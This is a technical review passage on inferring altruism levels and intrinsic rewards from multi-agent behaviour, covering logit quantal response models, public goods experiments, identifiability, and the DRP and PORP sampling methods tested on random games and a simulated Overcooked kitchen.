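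These individual weights still mix altruism with error, because the model assumes the same noise for everyone. Someone who picked a number of tokens at random in every situation would contribute 12.5 tokens on average. Their estimated altruism weight would be about 0.13, slightly above the participants' average of 0.12. Estimating a separate $\beta$ for each person would avoid the problem, but ten decisions are not much data for estimating two parameters.

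The experiment also bears on how to write altruism into a reward function. Villin and Dimitrakakis average over the other agents, so with a fixed $\lambda$ their formula predicts that contributions stay the same if a group grows and each member's benefit doesn't change. Contributions rose in three of the four comparisons of this kind. Goeree and colleagues' linear model adds up the benefits, so it predicts no change in contributions when the same total goes to three people instead of one. Contributions fell in all three comparisons of that kind, for example from 14.5 to 10.6 tokens. Participants' behaviour lay between the predictions of the two formulas, so an observer who compares groups of different sizes could draw wrong conclusions with either.

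A non-linear model, in which extra money is worth less the more a person earns, reproduced this pattern better, though its log-likelihood of −1,010.6 was almost the same. It also predicted contributions well in a new experiment with groups of up to 12, where the linear model overestimated the effect of group size. In the non-linear model, others' expected contributions do affect a person's choice, so Goeree and colleagues had to solve for an equilibrium for each pair of parameters they tried.

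### Kindness or confusion

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to remove the reasons for kindness from a public goods game and see how much giving remained. He assigned 120 students to three versions of the game, with new groups of five in each of ten rounds. In the regular version, participants were paid what they earned in the game. In the second, they were paid the same way but also learned how their earnings ranked within the group. In the third, their pay depended only on their rank, so contributing nothing was still the best way to earn money, but nobody could gain from mutual generosity.

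Participants contributed 44 per cent of their tokens in the regular version, 23 per cent when they saw their rank and 13 per cent when they were paid by rank. Andreoni classified people who contributed when paid by rank as confused. He attributed the additional contributors in the version that only showed rank to kindness, and left open why even more people contributed in the regular version. By this count, kindness explained between 43 and 67 per cent of cooperation. The share due to confusion fell from 81 per cent in the first round to 14 per cent in the last.

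Rank pay doesn't remove altruism completely from the logit model. The payments in a group add up to a fixed total $S$, so a person who earns $x$ and puts weight $\alpha$ on each other person has a utility of

$$x + \alpha(S - x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha S.$$

The last term is constant, so an altruist behaves like a selfish person with a lower $\beta$, and some of the altruism would look like random error. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the effect is small, lowering $\beta$ by only 10 per cent.

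Goeree and colleagues' estimates show that even when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed, the share of contributions due to kindness rather than confusion depends on how it is calculated. Averaged over the ten situations, their linear model predicts a contribution of 10.6 tokens. With the altruism removed but the noise kept, it predicts 8.4. With only the noise removed, it predicts 7.5, because people would contribute everything in three situations and nothing in the other seven. Altruism therefore accounts for about a fifth of contributions on the first calculation and about 70 per cent on the second.

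The experiments have not settled which motives matter most. *Motives for Giving* (Ashley, Ball and Eckel, 2010) reanalysed two repeated experiments and found support for inequality aversion but little for altruism or warm glow. By contrast, Goeree and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to their one-shot data and found that people preferred others to earn more, even when the others were already ahead. In repeated play, people can react to earlier rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

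### What units is altruism in?

As with a single agent, doubling everyone's rewards and halving a shared $\beta$ changes nobody's behaviour. The altruism levels also stay the same, because they are relative weights on rewards in the same units. In the public goods experiments, Goeree and colleagues' noise of 19 cents looks much larger than Anderson and colleagues' 2.6 cents, but each decision had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. If participants took this into account, the real stakes were a tenth as large and the noise was 1.9 cents, while the altruism weight was still 0.10.

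One $\beta$ may not suit everyone, however. Haile and colleagues cite experiments with asymmetric two-action games in which a logit QRE failed to fit until each player had a separate $\beta$. Suppose that Ana and Ben each have their own unknown $\beta_i$. For any positive numbers $c_A$ and $c_B$, we can then make the following changes to each agent $i$ with partner $k$:

$$r_i \to c_i r_i, \qquad \beta_i \to \frac{\beta_i}{c_i}, \qquad \lambda_i \to \lambda_i\,\frac{c_i}{c_k}.$$

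The effective reward $r_i + \lambda_i r_k$ becomes $c_i(r_i + \lambda_i r_k)$, and the change in $\beta_i$ cancels the factor $c_i$, so both agents behave exactly as before. Suppose Ana's altruism level is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. If we double Ben's rewards and halve his $\beta$, both levels become 0.4. The same behavior therefore fits two explanations. Either Ana is four times as altruistic as Ben, or they are equally altruistic and Ben wants things more strongly but chooses more erratically.

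From behaviour alone, an observer can infer at most the signs of the two altruism levels and their product, here 0.16. To infer more, the observer needs common units for the two agents' rewards. Experimenters use money, but a weight on Ben's money is not the same as a weight on his wellbeing, since a dollar may matter more to him than to Ana.

A third agent can also supply common units. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work in pairs, and each has a single altruism level that applies to both partners. After rescaling, Ana's level is $\lambda_A c_A/c_B$ with Ben and $\lambda_A c_A/c_C$ with Chloe. These must be equal, so $c_B = c_C$ unless $\lambda_A$ is zero. The same argument for Ben gives $c_A = c_C$. All three scales are then the same, and the rewards can only be rescaled together, which is harmless. Two agents with non-zero altruism levels are enough, provided the data already identify everything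 except the scales.

If all three levels are non-zero, the observer can also test the assumption that each person treats both partners alike. Let $w_{AB}$ be Ana's estimated weight on Ben, with each person's rewards in arbitrary units. The scales cancel around a circle of three people, so the assumption implies

$$w_{AB}\,w_{BC}\,w_{CA} = w_{AC}\,w_{CB}\,w_{BA}.$$

If Ana puts twice as much weight on Ben as on Chloe, and neither of them has a favourite, the left side is twice the right. But if Ben and Chloe are both selfish, both sides are zero. Ana's favouritism towards Ben would then look the same as equal concern for both, with Ben wanting things more strongly than Chloe.

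### Estimating rewards and temperature together

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* deals with the overall scale in two-player zero-sum games. It assumes that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$, and that both players have the same temperature $\tau = 1/\beta$. The method has three steps for a one-round game:

1. Estimate both players' policies from how often they take each action.
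2. Use least squares to find the ratio $\theta/\tau$ that best explains the log-odds of the actions.
3. Assume that the vector $\theta$ has a known length, usually 1. Dividing this length by the length of the estimated ratio gives $\tau$, and multiplying the ratio by $\tau$ gives $\theta$.

The paper proves that this determines both unknowns exactly when the feature matrix has full column rank and the players don't choose completely at random. In simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observations, the average error in $\theta$ was 0.12. A method given the true temperature of 2 had an error of 0.14. Given a temperature of 1 or 4 instead, the same method had errors of 0.50 and 1.04.

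Those last two errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true temperature halves the estimate of $\theta$, which alone causes an error of 0.5 because the simulation sets the true length of $\theta$ to 1. Assuming twice the temperature doubles the estimate and causes an error of 1. The new method avoids these errors because it is given this length. If the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features are still right. This held in the experiments for assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true length.

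The same assumption could fix the units of altruism in other games. If every agent's rewards had length 1, no agent's rewards could be rescaled separately. But this amounts to assuming that all agents care equally strongly about what they want, which is part of what the observer was trying to find out.

In a zero-sum game, the method couldn't estimate altruism even with such an assumption. Ben's reward is then the negative of Ana's, so her effective reward is $r_A - \lambda r_A = (1-\lambda)\,r_A$, and only the product $\beta(1-\lambda)$ affects her behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, Ana plays exactly as she would if she were selfish and had $\beta = 1$. Altruism towards Ben therefore makes her play look more random, while mild hostility makes it look less so.

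### If the errors are not logit

All these estimates depend on the logit formula. Haile and colleagues proved that without it, QRE can fit any behaviour. For example, suppose Ana is selfish and would lose 1 by giving. Nine times in ten she overestimates the value of giving by 1.5, and otherwise she underestimates it by 13.5. She makes no error about the value of keeping. She then gives 90 per cent of the time, even though her errors average zero.

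Their theorem extends this to every action and player in any finite one-shot game. It holds even if a player's errors must either be independent across actions or have the same distribution for each action. Together, the two requirements restrict behaviour, but sometimes only slightly. For example, a logit QRE may rule out little in a symmetric game with two actions. A good fit in a single game is therefore weak evidence for the model, and weaker still when altruism is another free parameter. Haile and colleagues recommend comparing related games under explicit assumptions about how the errors may change between them.

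*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) answers this criticism, which had circulated in a working paper since 2003. It drops the logit formula but keeps four conditions: every action has a positive probability, the probabilities change continuously with expected payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. The last condition rules out the selfish Ana who gives 90 per cent of the time.

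In the donation game, these conditions are enough to measure altruism without knowing $\beta$ or the exact distribution of errors. Ana gives exactly half the time when giving and keeping are equally good, which happens at a cost of

$$c = \lambda b + g.$$

An experimenter can raise the cost of giving until Ana gives half the time, then repeat this for another value of $b$. If the costs are 1.5 at $b = 3$ and 2.5 at $b = 5$, then $\lambda = 0.5$ and there is no warm glow. Palfrey and Prisbrey's thresholds work similarly, which makes them less sensitive to the form of the noise than the likelihood estimates. The method still requires errors that don't favour either option. If Ana tended to press the left-hand button and that button meant giving, her habit would look like a warm glow.

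## How are rewards and altruism levels computed from data?

In a donation experiment, the experimenter sets every payoff, so a few dozen choices can be enough to infer Ana's altruism level. When the payoffs are also unknown, there are many more values to infer. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated kitchen, the observer has to infer 17,100 intrinsic rewards for each of three cooks, plus three altruism levels.

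There are too many combinations to check them all, so Villin and Dimitrakakis sample from the posterior distribution. For example, the share of samples in which Ana's $\lambda$ is positive estimates the probability that she is altruistic. They propose two methods. The *Direct Reward Posterior* (DRP) solves for the equilibrium that each candidate reward implies and compares it with the demonstrations. The *Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior* (PORP) first estimates the agents' policies, then searches for rewards that would explain them.

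### Sampling with noisy steps

Both methods use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. The program starts from a random guess and repeatedly changes all the unknowns a little. Each change combines a step in the direction that raises the posterior probability fastest with some random noise. If $\psi$ is the list of unknowns and $D$ the demonstrations, the update is

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\,\nabla_\psi \log P(\psi_t\mid D) + \eta_t,$$

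where the noise $\eta_t$ has mean zero and variance $\epsilon_t$. Without the noise, the guess would climb to the nearest peak and stay there. With it, the guess keeps wandering, and if the steps are small it spends time in each region roughly in proportion to the region's probability.

Suppose the posterior for one altruism level is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.002$, each step moves the guess a tenth of the way to 0.5 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.045. In the long run, the guesses average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.103, close to the correct 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.115, so the program overstates the uncertainty.

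In an earlier version of the same work, *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) also tried Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects each one. Langevin steps worked better with PORP. The authors expect these steps to converge quickly because, they argue, a Gaussian prior on the rewards makes the log-posterior strongly concave, which would give it a single peak.

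The posterior can have more than one peak. In the kitchen where Ben has no choices, Ana behaves exactly the same whether she is kind and Ben likes tomatoes or she is hostile and Ben dislikes them. Halfway between these explanations, Ana is selfish and Ben is indifferent. Because she still dislikes passing, she would then pass 31 per cent of the tomatoes instead of the observed 73 per cent. With enough data, the posterior is therefore high near both explanations and low between them. A program that takes small steps may stay near one peak and overstate the probability that Ana is kind. Running it from several different starting guesses could reveal the problem.

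### DRP: solving for the equilibrium at every step

DRP works as follows:

1. Start with random rewards and altruism levels for all agents.
2. For each group, draw $\beta$ from its prior and solve for the QRE under the current guess.
3. Calculate how a small change in each reward and altruism level would change the log-probability of the group's recorded actions.
4. Add up these gradients over the groups, add the gradient of the log-prior, and take a noisy step.
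5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, discard the early guesses, and keep the rest as samples.

Ana has the same intrinsic rewards and altruism level in every group she belongs to. If a guess at these values fits her behaviour with Ben but not with Chloe, the gradient from Chloe's group moves the program away from that guess.

Step 2 takes most of the computation, because the program has to compute a new equilibrium for every group each time the guess changes. Step 3 also has to account for agents' responses to each other, since a change in Ana's altruism changes her policy, then Ben's, then hers again. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose a gradient-based sampler because they expect policies to change smoothly with rewards. In the stag hunt at $\beta = 1$, however, the low-stag equilibrium disappears when $\lambda$ passes 1.12. The predicted probability of stag then jumps from 14 per cent to almost 100, and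 the gradient on one side of the jump gives no information about the other side.

### PORP: starting from the observed policies

PORP reverses the order:

1. For each group, sample policies $\pi$ that fit the recorded actions, with probability proportional to $P(\pi)\prod_t \pi(\mathbf{a}_t\mid s_t)$. Rewards play no part in this step.
2. Start with random rewards and altruism levels.
3. For each group, pick one of the sampled policies at random, draw $\beta$ from its prior, and measure how far the policy is from equilibrium under the current guess.
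4. Take a noisy step that tends to reduce this distance and also follows the prior.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, discard the early guesses, and keep the rest.

If Ana passed nine tomatoes out of ten in some state, passing rates sampled under a uniform prior have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If she passed 900 out of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 1 point. PORP computes rewards from many sampled policies instead of one estimate, so the rewards reflect this uncertainty.

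A *gap function* $\Delta_{R,\beta}(\pi)$ measures the distance from equilibrium. It is zero if the policies are an equilibrium under reward $R$, and the weight of a reward falls exponentially as the gap grows:

$$P(R\mid\pi,\beta) = \frac{1}{Z_{\pi,\beta}}\,P(R)\,e^{-c\,\Delta_{R,\beta}(\pi)}.$$

The number $c$ sets how strictly the observer expects agents to be near equilibrium, and $Z_{\pi,\beta}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The algorithm as printed adds the gradient of the gap in step 4, which would increase the gap. The formula requires subtracting it.)

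### Two ways to measure the gap

The *QRE Imitation Gap* is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

$$\Delta^{\text{QIG}}_{R,\beta}(\pi) = \max_i\,\max_{\pi_i'}\,\sum_s \Big(V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s)\Big).$$

The values include the entropy bonus. Calculating this gap requires finding each agent's best response, which means solving a single-agent planning problem for every agent.

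The *Policy Stability Gap* compares each agent's policy with a soft response $\sigma_i$:

$$\Delta^{\text{PSG}}_{R,\beta}(\pi) = \max_i\,\sum_s\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sigma_i(a\mid s)}, \qquad \sigma_i(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,a))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta\,\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,b))}.$$

The inner sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only when the two are identical.

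Take one state that never changes and two actions. Ana passes 90 per cent of the time. The candidate reward is 2 for passing and 1 for keeping, and $\beta = 1$, so her soft response is to pass 73.1 per cent of the time. The stability gap is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.731} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.269} = 0.187 - 0.099 = 0.088.$$

If the candidate rewards are swapped, the soft response is to pass only 26.9 per cent of the time, and the gap rises to 0.888. With $c = 15$, the value in the earlier version of the paper, the weights before applying the prior are $e^{-1.32} = 0.27$ for the original rewards and $e^{-13.3} = 0.0000016$ for the swapped ones. A reward that favours passing by $\log 9 = 2.20$ has a gap of zero and a weight of 1.

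The program can calculate the stability gap without solving for an equilibrium because it holds every policy at its sampled value, including the agent's own policy in future steps. Each agent's values then satisfy a system of linear equations with one unknown per state:

$$V_i(s) = \sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\Big(R_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)\Big) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)\,V_i(s').$$

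Here $T^{\pi}$ gives the state transitions when all agents follow $\pi$. The program solves these equations, computes $\bar{Q}_i^{\pi}$, and applies the exponential formula, without having to adjust any policy to the others.

The one-state example also shows how the two gaps are related. Ana's policy earns an average reward of 1.9 and an entropy bonus of 0.325 per step, for a total of 2.225. The best possible total is $\log(e^2 + e^1) = 2.313$, so her policy loses 0.088 per step. This loss equals the stability gap here, and in general it is the stability gap divided by $\beta$. The imitation gap is the discounted sum of this loss over all steps, which is 0.88 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

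Because of this division, the imitation gap can be small even for rewards that explain little. A constant reward predicts that Ana passes half the time, which gives a stability gap of 0.37 at any $\beta$. Its imitation gap shrinks towards zero as $\beta$ rises, because all actions are equally good and an agent loses nothing by choosing one over another. The earlier version used an imitation gap without the entropy bonus. A constant reward then fits any behaviour perfectly, so that version needed a prior that ruled out nearly constant rewards.

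Neither gap removes the ambiguity about altruism, because all four explanations for Ana passing Ben 73 per cent of the tomatoes have a gap of zero in that pairing. Suppose she then passes only 31 per cent to Chloe, who doesn't want tomatoes. The selfish explanation still predicts 73 per cent, which gives a stability gap of 0.77 over the two states, while the kind explanation has a gap of zero. With $c = 15$, the second pairing makes the selfish explanation about 100,000 times less plausible.

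### Does PORP assume rationality?

Both gaps in PORP measure distance from a QRE, so the method favours rewards under which the observed behaviour is one. PORP therefore assumes that agents come close to playing a QRE, while DRP assumes that they play one exactly. Villin and Dimitrakakis say instead that PORP needs no behavioural assumption such as QRE, only a prior on how near to optimal the agents' policies are.

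With one group, this tolerance makes little difference. If the rewards are unrestricted, any set of policies that gives every action a positive probability is a QRE for some reward. If Ana passes tomatoes out of habit, PORP can find a reward that makes the habit look rational. With several groups, a single reward may not fit everything she does, and the tolerance then allows for the behavior it doesn't fit. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether their gaps capture how people are irrational.

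The choice of $c$ also determines how certain the results look. For $n$ choices with observed frequencies $\pi$, the ordinary likelihood of a soft response $\sigma$ is proportional to $e^{-n\,D(\pi\|\sigma)}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. PORP with the stability gap replaces $n$ with $c$, so $c = 15$ treats every state as if the observer had seen 15 choices there, even if the real number is 1,000 or zero. In a state nobody visited, the sampled policies come from a prior centred on random choice, so the program looks for rewards that leave the agents indifferent there.

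### What the algorithms approximate

The constant $Z_{\pi,\beta}$ is the total weight that all possible rewards receive for a given policy. Leaving it out gives too much influence to policies that many rewards can nearly explain. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat it as equal for all sampled policies, arguing that the policies become more alike as data accumulate. Their theoretical bound shrinks slowly, so they also checked this assumption on random games of several sizes. They estimated the constant for 200 sampled policies, using as few as three demonstrations of 100 steps, and found that it typically varied by no more than 20 per cent.

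A 20 per cent difference is small compared with the one-state example, where the weights differed by a factor of more than 100,000. However, the check used test rewards drawn close to the true ones, so it provides little evidence about the weight of very different rewards. It also compared policies, not values of $\beta$. In the one-state game, doubling $\beta$ halves the range of reward differences that fit, so with a flat prior it also halves the constant.

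$Z_{\pi,\beta}$ doesn't depend on the reward, so it drops out of the gradient in step 4 of the printed algorithm. The algorithm has a different problem, which is that it draws a new policy and a new $\beta$ at each step and therefore averages the logarithms of the weights, whereas the posterior formula averages the weights themselves. DRP makes the same substitution with its likelihood. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so that Ana keeps a tomato with probability 0.269 or 0.047. The correct average is 0.158, but averaging the logarithms gives 0.113, which overstates the evidence from an occasional slip. The earlier version proposed summing the probabilities over a grid of $\beta$ values, which avoids this error.

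### What the priors contribute

The program keeps each intrinsic reward between 0 and 1 by passing an unrestricted parameter through an S-shaped function. The prior on that parameter is Gaussian with mean zero, which corresponds to a reward of 0.5. If every reward were 0.5, agents would behave as if every reward were zero. The reported standard deviation is 1/40 for DRP and 1/6 for PORP, and the PORP prior puts 95 per cent of rewards between 0.42 and 0.58. Villin and Dimitrakakis found that both methods performed poorly when the prior was much tighter or much looser. With a nearly uniform prior, the methods' reward estimates were no better than random guesses.

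The prior on the altruism level is uniform from −5 to 5. This sounds neutral, but where the data leave $\lambda$ open, the prior on rewards can still push it one way or the other. In the kitchen with Ben, Ana's advantage from passing is $p + \gamma(g + \lambda b)$, where $p$ and $g$ are again her own rewards for passing and for Ben having a tomato, and $b$ is his reward for having it. Suppose the observer knows from her behaviour that the advantage is 0.5, and puts independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ on $p$, $g$ and $b$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the advantage then has a prior variance of

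$$s^2\,(1.81 + 0.81\lambda^2).$$

If $s = 1$, an altruism level of 0 is 3.3 times as probable as a level of 5. If $s = 0.1$, levels of 5 and −5 are each 162 times as probable as 0. This happens because a tight prior makes large rewards implausible, and an extreme altruism level lets small rewards explain the same behaviour. The observer would conclude that Ana has strong feelings about Ben, either positive or negative, although the data contain no information about how she feels.

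The program also uses an S-shaped function to keep $\lambda$ within its bounds. A uniform prior on $\lambda$ then requires an extra term in the gradient, which the printed algorithms don't show. Without that term, and with the underlying parameter limited to the range −9 to 9 as in the experiments, 76 per cent of the prior probability would fall on values of $\lambda$ above 4 or below −4.

Villin and Dimitrakakis use an exponential prior for $\beta$, which is highest at zero, because they expect mostly consistent behaviour. In the final version of the paper, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, this prior would instead favour random choice. A change of notation probably explains this, since $\beta$ stood for the temperature in the earlier version. The simulation settings of 0.1 and 0.05 also look like temperatures, because an agent with an inverse temperature of 0.1 would choose an action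 worth 1 more than the alternative only 52.5 per cent of the time. In tests, the reward estimates stayed accurate whether the prior on $\beta$ was uniform or sharply peaked.

### Computing time

Villin and Dimitrakakis report these average running times for their random benchmark games:

| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, stability gap | 384 seconds | 296 seconds |
| PORP, imitation gap | 684 seconds | 277 seconds |
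| DRP | 6,200 seconds | 900 seconds |

DRP took an hour and 43 minutes with several groups, about 16 times as long as PORP with the stability gap. DRP and the imitation gap ran on a CPU because both were faster on it than on a GPU. The kitchen experiments omit both because they would have taken too much computation.

All the methods need a full table of transition probabilities, which limits the size of the game. A game for two cooks with 3,420 states and 25 joint actions needs a table with 292 million entries. A third cook would multiply the number of joint actions by five and add many states. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the largest kitchen that fitted in the graphics card's memory.

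### Estimators with error guarantees

Neither method comes with an error bound. Liao and colleagues prove error bounds for two-player zero-sum games with entropy regularisation. For a one-round game, they apply least squares to the log-odds of the actions, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* does. For games with $H$ steps, they work backwards from the last step, estimating the Q-values and subtracting the estimated value of the next state to find the reward. The error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of recorded games, so halving the error takes about four times as many games.

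Least squares needs linear equations, but the altruism model's equations are non-linear because they multiply $\lambda_i$ by $r_k$. If the altruism levels were known, the equations would be linear in the intrinsic rewards and the agents' values. An observer could therefore run least squares for many candidate levels and compare the fits, but the existing error bounds wouldn't cover that search. Liao and colleagues also assume that one reward function describes both players, that the observer knows $\beta$, and that the game has a last step.

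Their main guarantee requires the players to visit every state with probability at least $C$ at every step, and the number of recorded games to exceed a multiple of $1/C^2$. With 3,420 states, $C$ can be at most 1/3,420, so the guarantee would apply only after more than 100 million games. Villin and Dimitrakakis used 1,000 demonstrations in their kitchen environment. Liao and colleagues offer an alternative that estimates the policies without this requirement by assuming that a formula with few parameters describes them. This alternative bounds the average error across the states the players visit, so the estimates can still be poor in rarely visited states.

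When the data don't determine the rewards, Liao and colleagues report a *confidence set*, which contains all the parameters that fit the estimated policies to within a tolerance. They prove that, with high probability, this set includes every parameter compatible with the true equilibrium. For Ana and Ben alone, such a set would include every altruism level.

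## How well do the algorithms recover altruism in simulated games?

In a simulation, researchers choose the agents' rewards and altruism levels, so they can check the estimates against the true values. Villin and Dimitrakakis used randomly generated games to test whether their methods recover altruism, and a simulated kitchen to test whether the inferred rewards are accurate enough to build a helpful partner.

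### Random games

Each game in the main test has 512 states and three players drawn from a pool of four agents. Each player has five actions. Randomly selected state-action pairs give an agent a reward of 1, and all others give 0. Altruism levels are uniformly distributed between −5 and 5, and the agents play a QRE. Every method receives 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or 50 from each of the four possible groups.

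The table gives the mean squared error in the altruism level, averaged over ten runs and scaled so that random guessing scores 1:

| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| PORP, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

Random guessing is an easy standard to beat. A guess drawn uniformly from −5 to 5 has a mean squared error of 16.7. Always answering zero, without using the data, would give an error of 8.3 and a score of 0.5, which is better than MAMQL's. PORP's score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in $\lambda$, which is accurate enough to tell a strong altruist from a strongly hostile agent, but not mild kindness from mild hostility. With one group, the typical error was 2.4 for PORP and 1.0 for DRP. MA-AIRL's score is close to 3.5, the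 worst average possible for estimates between −5 and 5, so its estimates either mostly had the wrong sign or fell outside the range.

PORP's one-group results also varied widely between runs. The standard error of 0.133 implies a standard deviation of about 0.42, which is larger than the average error. DRP's standard deviation was only about 0.03.

The errors in intrinsic rewards followed the same pattern. PORP's error was about seven times as large with one group as with several, and MAMQL's was 23 times as large as PORP's with several. (The published table attaches a factor of 1,000 to these errors, which doesn't fit a scale where guessing scores 1, so only the ratios are clear.)

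### How many groups help

A second set of games has four players, 16 states and a pool of six agents, which allows 15 different groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis varied both the number of groups and the total number of demonstrations. With one group, it was extremely difficult to recover altruism or intrinsic rewards. Five groups were enough to reduce the errors substantially. The drawback of adding more groups was that, for a given total, each group supplied fewer demonstrations.

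DRP did worse in these games, and its errors grew with more demonstrations. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that equilibria become harder to fit with larger datasets. If the model and priors are right, a correctly computed posterior mean should not, on average, become less accurate with more data, so the problem probably lies in the priors or in DRP's approximations. For example, more data make the posterior's peaks narrower, so a sampler that takes small steps is more likely to get stuck at the wrong one.

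### Noise and priors

In further tests with 343 states and five runs per setting, Villin and Dimitrakakis varied how consistently the agents chose. Recovery was poor when choices were nearly random, because such choices hardly depend on rewards. It was also poor when choices were nearly deterministic, because they show which action is best but not by how much. PORP with the stability gap was stable for values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.5.

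The good results in the main test are further evidence that its setting of $\beta = 0.1$ is a temperature, not an inverse temperature. With an inverse temperature of 0.1, a reward difference of 1 would shift the log-odds between two actions by only 0.1. The one-group record contains about 78 choices per action in each state, so the standard error of those log-odds would be about 0.16. That is too large to tell reliably which of two actions had a reward of 1 and which had a reward of 0. With a temperature of 0.1, agents would choose the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time when the rewards differed by 0.1, and almost always when they differed by 1.

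A badly chosen prior on rewards can make the reward estimates no better than guesses, and the altruism estimates were more sensitive to such settings than the reward estimates. In a simulation, researchers can find a prior width that works by comparing the results with the true rewards. They couldn't do this with people, because their true rewards are unknown.

### Why DRP needed only one group

In theory, one group's behaviour is not enough to determine the altruism level, yet DRP did almost as well with one group as with several. The difference was less than two standard errors. The prior and the bounds on rewards probably supplied the missing information.

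The bounds are most restrictive in states where one action is worth 0 and another is worth 1. If half of an agent's state-action pairs earned a reward, 94 per cent of states would contain both values, compared with 41 per cent if one in ten did. The bounds serve a similar purpose to the known length of the reward vector in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*.

Repeating the one-group experiment with true rewards between 0.3 and 0.7, but keeping the program's bounds at 0 and 1, could test this explanation. The bounds would then exclude far fewer alternatives, so DRP's advantage should shrink. PORP did much worse with the same bounds, possibly because it uses a different prior and weights every state equally, regardless of how much data there is.

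### A kitchen with an adjustable partner

The kitchen experiment is based on the video game Overcooked. Three chefs work in shifts of two, and each has a different intrinsic reward. The first gets 1 for delivering a soup, the second for either cooking or delivering one, and the third for cooking one. They can help each other by leaving ingredients on a table, or get in the way by blocking the pot. Their altruism levels lie between −0.25 and 0, so they are slightly hostile at most.

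Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each method 1,000 demonstrations, either from the first two chefs alone or spread over all three pairs. They then replaced one of the first two chefs with an AI partner. If it replaces the first chef, the partner maximises

$$\hat r_1(s,a_1) + \lambda_{\text{AI}}\,\hat r_2(s,a_2),$$

where $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the inferred intrinsic rewards and $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ is an altruism level that the experimenters choose, from −8 to 8. The remaining chef selfishly pursues their own true reward. The comparison is with an ideal partner that has the same altruism level and knows the true rewards.

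These are the average errors over five runs:

| Method | Altruism level | Intrinsic rewards | Partner's policy | Remaining chef's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three groups | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one group | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one group | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying actions | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

The last column measures how far the chef's total reward was from what it would have been with the ideal partner. With three groups, PORP's partner came close to the ideal at every altruism level. Copying the demonstrations produced the worst results for the chef, although the copied policy was closer to the ideal partner's than MAMQL's was. A copied policy cannot be made kinder or more hostile. Some actions also matter far more than others, so a partner that chooses well almost everywhere can still greatly reduce the chef's reward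 by standing in front of the pot.

### How a partner set to be kind can do harm

With MAMQL's rewards, raising the partner's altruism level did not make the remaining chef better off, and sometimes made them worse off. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute this to MAMQL's failure to separate the chefs' intrinsic rewards from their altruism.

The earlier kitchen with Ana and Ben shows how this can happen. Her behaviour there fits a kind Ana ($\lambda = 1$) and a Ben who gains 1 from having a tomato, but it fits a hostile Ana ($\lambda = -1$) and a Ben who loses 1 equally well. Suppose the truth is the first, but an observer settles on the second and replaces Ana with an AI partner. The partner keeps her cost of 0.4 for passing, and the observer sets its altruism level. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 2$, it passes at these rates:

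| Partner's altruism level | Ben's reward inferred correctly | Ben's reward inferred with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7% | 73% |
| 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 73% | 7% |
| 2 | 94% | 1% |

The more altruistic the partner is set to be, the fewer tomatoes Ben gets, so he would be better off with a partner set to be hostile. The observer's model nevertheless predicted Ana's original behaviour perfectly, because its mistake about her altruism cancelled its mistake about Ben's reward. Replacing her altruism level with a chosen one removed the first mistake but left the second.

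Even small errors in the chef's inferred reward can dominate the partner's decisions at $\lambda_{\text{AI}} = 8$, because the partner gives that reward eight times the weight of its own.

### What the kitchen says about altruism

The kitchen is a better test of inferring intrinsic rewards than of inferring altruism. The experimenters give the partner a new altruism level, so it doesn't use the levels inferred for the chefs. The chefs' true levels were also so close to zero that the altruism scores are hard to interpret. If random guesses again come from the full range of −5 to 5, PORP's score of 0.008 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, which is as wide as the whole range the chefs' true levels came from. Always answering zero would give a lower error score of about 0.0025, or a third of PORP's.

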